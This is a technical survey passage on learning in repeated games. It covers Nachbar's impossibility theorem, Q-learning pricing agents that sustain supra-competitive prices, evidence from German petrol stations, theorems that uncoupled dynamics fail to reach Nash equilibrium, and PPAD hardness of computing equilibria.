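Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that players can hardly have suitable beliefs unless they are already partly coordinated before the first round. In fictitious play, for example, each player believes that the opponent chooses with the same unknown probabilities in every round, and would learn those probabilities if the belief were true. But each player's best response to this belief changes with the history of play, so neither uses fixed probabilities. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) compares this to each player being sure that it is more sophisticated than the other.

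Nachbar's theorem concerns the set of strategies that each player considers possible. In a large class of games, these sets cannot meet three requirements together:

- Each player can learn to predict any strategy in its set.
- Each player has a best response among the strategies its opponent considers possible.
- The sets are broad and similar for both players, so that they don't presuppose a particular equilibrium.

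Matching pennies shows why. For any deterministic strategy of the row player, the column player has a strategy that mismatches it in every round, which Nachbar calls its "evil twin". The row player loses 1 per round against the twin, but would lose nothing on average by tossing a coin. A row player who considered the twin possible would learn to predict it and abandon the original strategy. That strategy can therefore be a best response only if the row player has ruled out the twin from the start. Yet the twin is hardly more complicated than the original, because it makes the same calculation and plays the opposite side of the coin. Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, because a random strategy is a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best responses too.

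The earlier paper proves the conflict for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some coordination games, however patient the players are. It also proves it for impatient players in every game where neither player has a weakly dominant action. The later paper shows that the conflict persists even if players randomise and aim only for approximate best responses.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the paths of play that optimising players would produce. In the coordination game with payoffs of 10, the evil twin of "always A" is "always B". Both strategies earn nothing when they meet, so no player who could predict its opponent would stick to the twin. If players can disregard such opponents, suitable beliefs exist for many coordination games. In matching pennies the twin wins every round, so the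 argument fails there, at least when players are impatient.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) instead constructs a very large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, and best responses for Bayesian players with reasonable priors over the set. This is possible because strategies may consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Bayesian players with beliefs over this set converge to an ε-equilibrium in any known repeated game.

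But the players are in a sense coordinated before play, because they all share one oracle that selects a single consistent solution to their beliefs about one another. A program can approximate the strategies ever more closely but can never determine how close the approximation is. The result is therefore asymptotic in computing time as well as in rounds.

Foster and Young's *Impossibility of predicting* (2001) describes very simple games in which players are uncertain about payoffs. Rational players in these games almost never learn to predict their opponents, even approximately, or come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

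### Q-learners that set prices

Q-learners need no beliefs about strategies. To give one a memory, researchers let the actions of the last round serve as its state s, as in M-Qubed and the version that won Bouzy and Métivier's tournament with a million rounds per game. After taking action a and receiving a reward r, the player looks ahead to the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

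In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such learners compete as firms. Each firm has a unit cost of 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a choice of 15 prices. The prices range from just below the stage-game equilibrium price, about 1.47, to just above the monopoly price, about 1.92, which maximises joint profit. Each firm estimates a value for each of its 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of last-round prices, which makes 3,375 values. Both firms begin by choosing at random, and the probability of a random choice in round t falls as e^(−βt).

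The researchers tried 100 values of α and 100 of β, with 1,000 sessions for each pair. A session ended once neither firm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 rounds when exploration was brief and several million when it was extensive.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0 at the stage-game equilibrium to 1 at monopoly. The average was between 0.70 and 0.90 at every setting. They then checked whether the final strategies were in equilibrium. After exploration ends, a firm's price depends only on last round's prices. Its rival therefore faces a single-agent decision problem, so they could compute the best response exactly. In the main experiment, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, both firms played best responses in half the sessions.

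| Final prices | Share of sessions | Profit on the 0–1 scale | Sessions in which both firms play best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64% | 0.86 | 67% |
| Cycle of two rounds | 24% | 0.85 | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 0.79 | 3% |
| All sessions | 100% | 0.85 | 51% |

In the other half, the firms earned almost as much as they would have by playing a best response. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing one was only 0.2 per cent of a firm's discounted profit, measured in the states that occurred in settled play. The strategies were very rarely subgame perfect, although the average loss over all 225 states was below 2 per cent.

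Few studies of learning in repeated games come this close to measuring distance from equilibrium, in this case an equilibrium of the repeated game. To see what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single round after play had settled. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then went back up, mostly within five to seven rounds. When both firms had charged 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, and the forced cut cost the deviating firm 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit. More than 95 per cent of cuts to the short-run best price were unprofitable. The firms never learned grim trigger. With so much random exploration, two firms playing it would soon have been stuck in mutual punishment.

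High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because learners that fail to optimise can also produce them. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that punishment needs. Firms without memory made profits only slightly above the stage-game level. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit measure dropped to 0.16, and 0.12 of that could come from rounding the equilibrium price up to the next available one.

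### Slow learning and the choice of settings

The number of rounds is the most obvious weakness. At the midpoint of the grid, sessions took 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years if firms change prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They deliberately chose a slow algorithm because faster ones require more arbitrary design decisions. They add that profits start to rise long before strategies settle, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation before using them.

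In their own test of such training, they paired trained firms with new partners and switched exploration off. The profit measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its old level. The firms had thus largely learned to coordinate with one particular rival. A pair of strategies can be in equilibrium even if each does badly against an unfamiliar rival from the same experiment.

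The results also depend on the settings. Strategies stopped changing only when exploration had almost ended, so play settled partly because of the exploration schedule the researchers imposed. When exploration ended early, the firms often failed to reach best responses, although the average loss never exceeded 1.2 per cent. The profit measure fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. When one firm entered and left the market at random, the measure fell below 0.60, and fewer than 10 per cent of sessions ended in equilibrium.

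Other algorithms may behave differently. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) report that economists disagree on whether pricing algorithms will coordinate, because some combinations of algorithms make markets more competitive and the outcome may depend on how the algorithms learn.

### A proof that Q-learners can come to cooperate

Simulations of this kind left open whether anyone could prove such an outcome. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues did so for a much smaller game in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023; final version 2025). Their players remember one round, so there are four states. Three symmetric strategies are stable under the learning rule: always defecting, a one-round version of grim trigger, and "Pavlov", which cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise.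 All three are also subgame perfect equilibria when the conditions for them hold.

Pavlov is an equilibrium only if the discount factor exceeds

(temptation − reward) / (reward − punishment),

where the temptation is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, the reward is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and the punishment is the payoff for mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this ratio is exactly 1, so no discount factor is high enough and the theorem does not apply. A Pavlov player forgives after a single round of mutual defection, which is too mild a punishment for a gain of 2. If the temptation were 4, any discount factor above 1/2 would do.

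The proof starts from players who always defect. In an example with a temptation of 4 and a discount factor of 0.6, we first assume that the players never explore.

1. Both keep defecting, and their estimate of defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value, 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the initial estimate of cooperating in that state is above 2.5, cooperation eventually looks better and both switch to it.
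2. After a round of mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The estimate of defecting after mutual cooperation now moves towards 4.375, the value of alternating forever.
3. If the initial estimate of cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between 4.375 and 7.5, it comes out ahead. The players then cooperate in every round, which is worth 7.5, and never switch back.

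The initial estimate of cooperating after mutual defection must also be below 4.375. The starting values therefore have to be optimistic, but within limits. Bertrand and colleagues show in simulations that breaking any one of these limits prevents the players from reaching Pavlov. Each phase takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. With random exploration, the players still reach a cooperative strategy with high probability if the step size and exploration rate are small enough. That strategy may be Pavlov or the alternating one from step 2, which is not an equilibrium.

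This is a rare case of a theorem that predicts which of several equilibria learners reach and how the time to reach it scales. It also describes players who begin at the stage-game equilibrium and leave it. But the proof requires both players to act from one shared table of estimates, so they always agree on the preferred action. Two separate learners would have to arrive at compatible strategies. Bertrand and colleagues do not prove a result for that case, but they cite simulations in which separate learners cooperate most of the time and keep switching strategies. In their own simulations with a shared table, an exploration rate of 0.2 was enough to prevent cooperation altogether.

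### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets comes mainly from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and stations must report their prices publicly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how the software affected margins. The researchers could not observe which stations used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how many times a day each station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. As Clark and Ershov explain, they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this criterion, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

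Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. For example, a station facing new competition might be keener to adopt. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from its brand headquarters' decision, which they approximated by the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. This isolates the software's effect only if headquarters' decisions do not affect a station's margin in some other way.

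By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated the average effect at 9 per cent in markets with competition and 28 per cent in markets with two adopters, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. The result may also be specific to Germany. In Sweden, only a handful of stations used AI pricing between 2021 and 2023, and their margins were somewhat lower on average with it.

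The German pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since a tool that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, which resembles the punishments in the simulations. Its response to price increases did not change.

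None of this shows that the stations reached an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues could read each firm's complete strategy and compute the best response to it, but price data contain only the responses to situations that arose. A station's best response also depends on its costs and on how many customers it would lose at each price, and margins can rise even if a station could earn more by changing its strategy. The stations may not have learned independently, either. Harrington (2024) points out that many in Germany adopted software from a single outside developer, a2i Systems, so a common design could have produced the higher margins without learned coordination. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which would show how the algorithms respond to situations that do not appear in the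 price data.

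## Proofs that whole classes of learning rules fail to reach Nash equilibrium

Impossibility theorems cover every learning rule of a given kind, whereas a simulation can show only that one rule misses the equilibrium of one game. Their conclusions depend on their exact assumptions, and the theorems don't apply to several rules from earlier sections that violate just one assumption.

### The uncoupledness theorem

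Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, consider rules of the form

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x lists everyone's current mixed strategies and uᵢ is player i's own payoff function. Such a rule is uncoupled and deterministic, runs in continuous time, and has no memory beyond the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell also require F to be smooth and every eigenvalue of the linearised system at the equilibrium to have a negative real part, so that small disturbances die out exponentially. They don't require players to seek higher payoffs, as earlier impossibility results did.

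The theorem states that no such rule converges in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium. The proof uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player, with player 1 coming after player 3. Swapping the names of player 2's actions turns this into the three-player matching pennies game that was difficult for WoLF-PHC and policy prediction.

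Player i earns aᵢ for playing its first action against the next player's second, 1 for playing its second against the next player's first, and nothing if the actions match. In Jordan's game every aᵢ is 1, and the proof also uses games in which they are close to 1. Let xᵢ be the probability that player i chooses its first action. Player 3 is willing to randomise only if a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, so in equilibrium

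x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃).

The same formula holds for the other players. In Jordan's game everyone plays 1/2. If a₃ rises to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability becomes 0.524, although player 1's own payoffs are the same as before. The proof then takes four steps:

1. As a₃ varies, player 1's equilibrium probability covers a whole interval around 1/2, while the other two players stay at 1/2.
2. Play must rest at each of these equilibria. Player 1's rule can't depend on a₃, so in Jordan's game, too, player 1 must stand still whenever the others play 1/2 and its own probability lies in that interval.
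3. Player 1 therefore doesn't react to small changes in its own strategy. This makes the first diagonal entry of the linearised system zero, and the same argument applies to the other two players.
4. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, called the trace. Here the trace is zero, so the eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts.

If we vary a₂ and a₃ together, the same reasoning shows that player 1 doesn't react to small changes by player 3 either. The linearised system then has only three entries that may be nonzero, and its eigenvalues are the cube roots of their product. Unless the product is zero, at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, so play moves away from the equilibrium. If the product is zero, the proof doesn't rule out convergence slower than exponential.

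The theorem applies to any family of games that contains all games close to Jordan's. It doesn't identify a single game in which every rule fails. For example, if all players drift towards playing each action with probability 1/2, play converges to equilibrium in Jordan's game but not in nearby games.

Hart and Mas-Colell give a second example in which two players each choose a point in a disc. The centre is the only equilibrium, and near it each player's best response is twice the other's position. An uncoupled player has to move towards its best response, because in some other game with the same payoffs for that player, the opponent would want to stay where it is. But if both players are 0.1 from the centre in the same direction, each one's best response is 0.2 from the centre in that direction, so both move further away. This equilibrium is pure, and any deviation from it lowers the deviator's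 payoff, so the theorem also applies to pure equilibria.

The result does not rule out convergence to Nash equilibrium in special classes of games. In zero-sum and potential games, one player's payoffs reveal the other's incentives, so players have the information that the proof requires them to lack. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in all games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

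### Why random search escapes

Regret testing and similar searches are uncoupled, yet they reach equilibrium in almost every finite game. If player 1 in Jordan's game plays 0.6 and the others play 1/2, player 1 has no regret and keeps its strategy, as the proof requires, while player 3 could gain 0.1 and redraws its strategy. As in matching pennies, the players reach equilibrium only when their redraws happen to land near it together, and a smooth deterministic rule cannot make such jumps.

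*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* reports Babichenko's proof that no radically uncoupled rule, even a randomized one, leads to pure equilibria in almost all games that have them, though some lead to approximate equilibria. The theorem concerns rules with finite memory, so it does not conflict with Germano and Lugosi's result, in which players tighten their tests forever.

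### Adding memory

The 2003 theorem does not apply to a deterministic rule if players remember how their payoffs have been changing. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) points out that the theorem covers only rules that are both uncoupled and of "standard order", meaning that the current strategy is the player's only state variable. Shamma and Arslan had already shown in 2005 that rules with additional state variables can reach the equilibrium of Jordan's game.

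Let yᵢ be player i's probability minus 1/2. With a suitable unit of time, gradient play in Jordan's game follows dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ₊₁. This system has eigenvalues −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i, so play spirals outwards. If each player instead extrapolates its own payoffs one unit of time ahead and follows the gradient of that forecast, the eigenvalues become −0.5 and −0.5 ± 0.87i, and play converges. These players need only their own payoffs to make their forecasts, whereas Zhang and Lesser's players needed to know the opponent's gradient.

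In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) prove a general version for games made up of two-player interactions. For any isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some uncoupled rule with extra variables converges to it from nearby starting points, even if the payoffs change slightly. However, the theorem doesn't provide a way for players to find a rule that suits their game.

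No linear rule of this kind works in every game, either. Toonsi and Shamma prove that each one fails in some version of Jordan's game where one player's payoffs are multiplied by a constant, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. In the example above, a factor above 8 or below 1/8 makes the rule fail, even if players track changes in their payoffs almost instantly. With a small factor the forecasts are too weak to stop the spiral, and with a large one the players overreact to one another.

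The mixed equilibrium of a coordination game is harder to defend as a prediction. Toonsi and Shamma show that a rule from their class can make this equilibrium stable only if the learner is unstable by itself. Such a learner may fail to settle on the best action when payoffs are constant.

### Mixed equilibria and joint gains

As in Jordan's game, the trace is zero for gradient learners at any fully mixed equilibrium, because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own strategy and the gradient it follows depends only on the other players' strategies. The eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, so either at least one has a positive real part and play can escape, or all are imaginary and play circles the equilibrium in the linear approximation. For two players with two actions each, these two cases are the saddles and ellipses that Singh and colleagues found.

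So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, ask which of these equilibria players can still learn approximately. Players may respond to the same gradient with different movements, for instance by moving faster in some directions than others. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues stay imaginary for all such movements that still raise each player's own payoff. Their main result is that if the surrounding strategies also have this property, no nearby combination of strategies can improve the "strategic" part of every player's payoff. That part is the difference between what a player earns and what its equilibrium strategy would have earned against the same opponents.

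When each player has two actions, the proof takes one line. In the notation of the gradient section, the strategic parts are u·xy and u′·xy, where x and y are the players' distances from the equilibrium. Both can be positive only if u and u′ have the same sign, which is also when play escapes along a saddle. In the coordination game with payoffs of 10, both parts are 20xy, and the players gain by moving away from the equilibrium together. In matching pennies, the parts are 4xy and −4xy, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

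So and Ma describe this as collective rationality, but the restriction to strategic payoffs weakens the claim considerably. In the version of matching pennies where the row player wins 3 for matching on heads, the row player earns 1/3 in equilibrium and the column player earns 0. Both would do better if the row player showed heads with probability 0.4 and the column player with probability 0.6, earning 0.44 and 0.04. The equilibrium still passes So and Ma's test because the row player would have earned even more by keeping to its equilibrium strategy.

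They also prove a convergence result for players who move a small fraction of the way towards a smoothed best response, such as softmax, in each round. If the equilibrium is unique and the strategies around it are uniformly stable, play that starts close enough converges to the smoothed equilibrium at any low temperature, provided the steps are small. By choosing the temperature to suit the number of rounds T, players can get within order T^(−1/2) of Nash equilibrium. The guarantee is local, and how close play must start depends on the temperature.

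If the equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, some form of smoothing makes the nearby rest point unstable at every low temperature, whatever the step size. In Jordan's game, this happens even with ordinary softmax. Players can settle at 1/2 there only if the temperature is above 1/4.

### A game without a convergent dynamic

The obstacles so far come from what players know or how they react. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, allow a rule to use everyone's payoffs and unlimited computing power. They require only that it be deterministic and that the path of play depend continuously on the starting point. The theorem covers both rounds and continuous time. Convergence, however, has a demanding definition with two parts:

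- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Some continuous function V of the players' strategies falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium, and has the same value throughout each connected set of equilibria.

Mathematicians call V a Lyapunov function. Milionis and colleagues prove that no dynamic meets this definition in the following game, which Kohlberg and Mertens studied in 1986.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
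|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are pure equilibria: Top-Left, Top-Right, Middle-Right, Middle-Centre, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Left. Each cell shares a row or column with the next, and the last shares a column with the first. If one player randomises between two neighbouring cells while the other keeps its action fixed, the result is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop of six segments.

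The published proof uses Conley index theory, a branch of topology, but a simpler picture conveys the idea. The set of all strategy pairs has no holes, so we can stretch a film across the loop. Suppose every point of the film moves with the dynamic. Since V falls everywhere off the loop, the whole film must lie inside a thin tube around the loop after some finite time. The film's edge stays in place because every point on the loop is a rest point, and the film doesn't tear because the dynamic is continuous, so it still spans the loop. But no film can do that while staying inside the tube, since it would have to cross the hole in the middle.

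The argument needs a single time by which all the moving points have arrived. Milionis and colleagues discuss a disc where no such time exists. Every point moves straight up and slows to a stop at the edge, so every path converges to the edge. But points that start just inside the bottom edge have to cross the whole disc, and they take longer the closer they start to the edge, with no upper limit. No suitable function V exists for this disc, because V would have to decrease from bottom to top but have the same value along the whole edge.

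*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) therefore grades definitions of convergence by strength. It distinguishes ordinary convergence, in which every path ends at an equilibrium, from uniform convergence, which comes with a Lyapunov function. Each can be defined with or without requiring all equilibria to be rest points.

| Requirement | Kohlberg and Mertens's game | Nondegenerate games |
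|---|---|---|
| Every path converges, and all equilibria are rest points | Possible | Possible |
| Convergence is uniform, but play may leave some equilibria | Possible | Possible |
| Convergence is uniform, and all equilibria are rest points | Impossible | Possible |

For the second row, players can pick one equilibrium and always move straight towards it, passing through any others on the way. For the other possible cases, they can also move straight towards it, but at a speed proportional to their total gain from best responding, so they stop at any equilibrium they meet.

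The last row also shows why the game must be degenerate. Almost all games are nondegenerate and have only isolated equilibria, and in those games the distance to the chosen equilibrium serves as V. Milionis and colleagues extend their theorem to ε-equilibria in a set of games with positive measure, for some fixed ε. But the extension requires every ε-equilibrium to be a rest point, so it does not cover rules that keep improving on an approximate equilibrium. They also note that the theorem does not cover random dynamics, and that rules with memory need separate treatment with further assumptions.

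### Convergent dynamics that are too hard to compute

Players can move in a straight line towards an equilibrium only if they already know where it is. Biggar and colleagues ask whether any convergent dynamic can avoid this kind of difficulty. They call a dynamic locally tractable if, from any point, an algorithm can compute the next step in time polynomial in the size of the game's description. Known dynamics either lack this property or are not known to converge in all games.

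Biggar and colleagues prove that if the straight-line dynamic were locally tractable, then P = PPAD. A polynomial-time algorithm could then find Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt (the next section covers the evidence). The proof works because a single step of the dynamic gives a line through an equilibrium. In a two-player game, a line crosses only a few faces of the set of strategies. Each face fixes which actions have positive probability, so an algorithm can search each one for an equilibrium by solving linear equations.

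A second construction divides the set of strategies into slabs and sends play in each slab towards a different equilibrium, with adjustments near the borders to keep the motion continuous. If this dynamic were locally tractable, an algorithm could pick a random point and check whether the direction of motion there leads straight to an equilibrium. Almost surely, the direction does so if and only if the equilibrium is unique, so the algorithm could decide uniqueness. That problem is NP-hard, so randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in NP efficiently (NP = RP).

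Their theorem on Lyapunov functions covers many more dynamics. Suppose an algorithm can efficiently compute, for every game, both the next step of a convergent dynamic and the value of its Lyapunov function. Finding an equilibrium then becomes a local search in which each step measurably improves the value. All of PPAD would then lie inside PLS, the class of such search problems, and would therefore equal CLS, the overlap of the two classes. Most researchers believe that PPAD is larger than CLS.

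The theorem doesn't rule out the usual kind of convergence proof, in which V is the distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium. A proof can use such a V even though players can't compute it without knowing the equilibrium.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any locally tractable dynamic that converges in every game would imply P = PPAD, with or without a computable V. The conjecture does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because a dynamic whose steps are each easy to compute could still take exponentially many steps.

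They also explain why the conjecture will be hard to prove. The natural strategy would treat the dynamic as a black box, query it at polynomially many points, and work out an equilibrium from the answers. They model this as a game in which a prover, Bob, queries an adversary, Alice, who claims to have a convergent dynamic. Alice answers each query with an exponentially small step of a standard dynamic, which Bob could have computed without her. After the last query, she constructs a dynamic that agrees with all her answers and jumps straight to an equilibrium from almost everywhere else, so her claim is true even though her answers told Bob nothing new. If P differs from PPAD, Alice can always win, so a proof will probably need to use more than a dynamic's answers at polynomially many points.

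### Equilibrium or something else

Milionis and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibrium is a fundamentally incomplete description of long-run play. Their theorem is weak support for this broad conclusion because it concerns a rare kind of game and a strong kind of convergence. The instability of mixed equilibria is better evidence, but it counts against some equilibria much more than others. In coordination games, nearly all sensible learners leave the mixed equilibrium, so it is a poor prediction. In matching pennies, the failure of simple gradient rules reflects the rules more than the equilibrium, because a little smoothing or memory is enough to make play settle. Jordan's game is an intermediate case, where memory helps only if it suits the scale of the payoffs.

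Several researchers propose predicting whatever natural dynamics do converge to. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* argues for this using Conley's theory, and *α-Rank*, the ranking method from the section on tournaments, applies the same idea. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) develops it using sink equilibria, which Goemans and colleagues had introduced earlier. These are defined by arrows between cells of the payoff table. An arrow goes from one cell to another if a single player can make that switch without lowering its payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of cells that can all be reached from one another by following the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set.

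The coordination game has two sinks, A against A and B against B, so the mixed equilibrium is no longer predicted. In the version of Shapley's game shown earlier, both players earn 0 on the diagonal and at least 1 in every other cell, so no arrow leads from the other cells to the diagonal. The six cells off the diagonal form the only sink, and fictitious play cycles through them. An algorithm can find all sinks in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. Hakim and colleagues also give an efficient way to calculate the probability that players who start from pure strategies end in each sink under a noisy replicator equation.

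Sinks are less informative about competitive games. In rock-paper-scissors, all nine cells form a single sink, so it rules out no outcomes. A random walk along the arrows within a sink gives definite frequencies, but they can be wrong for other learners. In the version of matching pennies where the row player wins 3 for matching on heads, such a walk visits all four cells equally often, so the column player shows heads half the time. Under fictitious play, the column player shows heads 1/3 of the time in the long run, as in the Nash equilibrium.

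## Lower bounds on the time to reach equilibrium: computation and communication

Random search reaches equilibrium in almost every finite game, but the number of rounds it needs seems to grow exponentially with the number of actions. To find out whether a better learning rule could be fast in every general-sum game, researchers can study how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium from the full payoff table, or how much information players must exchange if each knows only its own payoffs.

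### The class PPAD

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. This approach doesn't suit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, because NP-hardness is designed for questions whose answer may be no, and every finite game has an equilibrium. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems for which the same kind of argument guarantees a solution.

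The model problem, called End-of-Line, concerns a finite set of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow into it and at most one out of it, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. We know one point where a line starts and have to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the known line has to end somewhere. But there may be 2ⁿ points, and we have only two small circuits, which compute the next and the previous point, so following the line could take about 2ⁿ steps.

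The 1964 Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games follows a line of this kind from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium. It is usually fast, but Savani and von Stengel constructed games in which it takes exponentially many steps.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and Chen and Deng extended this to two players in 2006. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to the class PPAD, and an efficient algorithm for it would solve every other problem in the class efficiently. The problem remains hard even if a moderately accurate answer is acceptable. As stated in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026), Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding a 1/N-equilibrium of an N-by-N game with payoffs between 0 and 1 is PPAD-hard, where 1/N is 0.01 if each player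 has 100 actions.

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack efficient algorithms, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, but there is indirect evidence. Decades of work have produced no efficient general algorithm for well-studied PPAD problems such as computing fixed points of continuous functions. In 1989 Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that an algorithm that can only evaluate the function point by point needs exponentially many evaluations to find a fixed point. Cryptographers have also shown that PPAD is hard if certain problems behind modern encryption are as hard as cryptographers assume.

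### From solving games to learning them

According to Biggar and colleagues, economists commonly reply that players will eventually reach equilibrium anyway. They may, but if they reached it quickly, a computer could also find it quickly by simulating them.

Suppose a learning rule whose updates take little computation guaranteed that the strategies after T rounds were an (N/√T)-equilibrium in every N-by-N game. A computer with the payoff table could simulate both players for N⁴ rounds and obtain a 1/N-equilibrium. For 100 actions, that is 100 million rounds. Any guarantee of reaching an ε-equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in N and 1/ε would likewise give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD. The same is true if only the average strategies converge. It is also true if the rule randomises and succeeds half the time, because the computer can check the result and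 start again if it fails.

This argument covers coupled rules as well as uncoupled ones. It doesn't cover AWESOME or Nash-Q, whose players call an equilibrium solver, so their updates are not cheap. It also leaves room for guarantees with a constant that depends on the payoffs, since that constant may be exponentially large for some games. Zero-sum games escape altogether because linear programming solves them in polynomial time. (The conjecture of Biggar and colleagues about tractable dynamics would go further and cover rules that take exponentially many cheap steps.)

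### Approximate equilibria

A fixed accuracy such as ε = 0.1 is easier to reach than 1/N. In 2003 Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes equally over a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. To see why, take any exact equilibrium and draw k actions at random from each player's strategy. If k is of order (log N)/ε², the sample probably gives a good estimate of what each of the opponent's N actions earns. Every action on a player's list was a best response in the exact equilibrium, so it is still nearly a best response. An algorithm can therefore try all pairs of such lists, which takes time

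N^(O((log N)/ε²)).

For fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only like log N. Ignoring constants, for N = 1,000 actions, N^(log₂ N) is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for N³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2ᴺ.

The problem is unlikely to be PPAD-hard at a fixed ε, because this algorithm would then solve all of PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. A matching lower bound therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ PPAD. The usual one is the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD (PPAD-ETH), which is the assumption that solving End-of-Line with circuits of size n takes about 2ⁿ time, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under this assumption, Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some small constant ε, no algorithm is much faster than trying all the lists.

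*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the lower bound to values of ε that shrink as the game grows. Earlier techniques gave an exponent of about (log N)/ε, and the paper raises it to nearly (log N)/ε², which matches the 2003 algorithm. The proof also assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for large ε. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best of these, by Li and Li, guarantees an ε of about 0.31 for two players.

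| ε in an N-by-N game with payoffs from 0 to 1 | What researchers know |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.31 | Polynomial-time algorithm |
| Between a small constant and 0.31 | Quasi-polynomial algorithm, no matching lower bound |
| At or below that small constant, but fixed | Quasi-polynomial algorithm, nearly optimal under PPAD-ETH |
| 1/N | PPAD-hard |

An ε of 0.31 is too coarse for most purposes, since a player could still gain almost a third of the payoff range. The guarantees get worse with more players. Deng and colleagues prove that for every ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which the problem takes quasi-polynomial time under PPAD-ETH, even if most players are allowed to be further than ε from a best response.

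These results rule out guarantees for learners that are polynomial in both N and 1/ε, and also those that are polynomial in N only when ε is fixed. For example, a learning rule that needed N^(1/ε) rounds and whose updates were quick to compute would contradict PPAD-ETH.

### What changed in 2026

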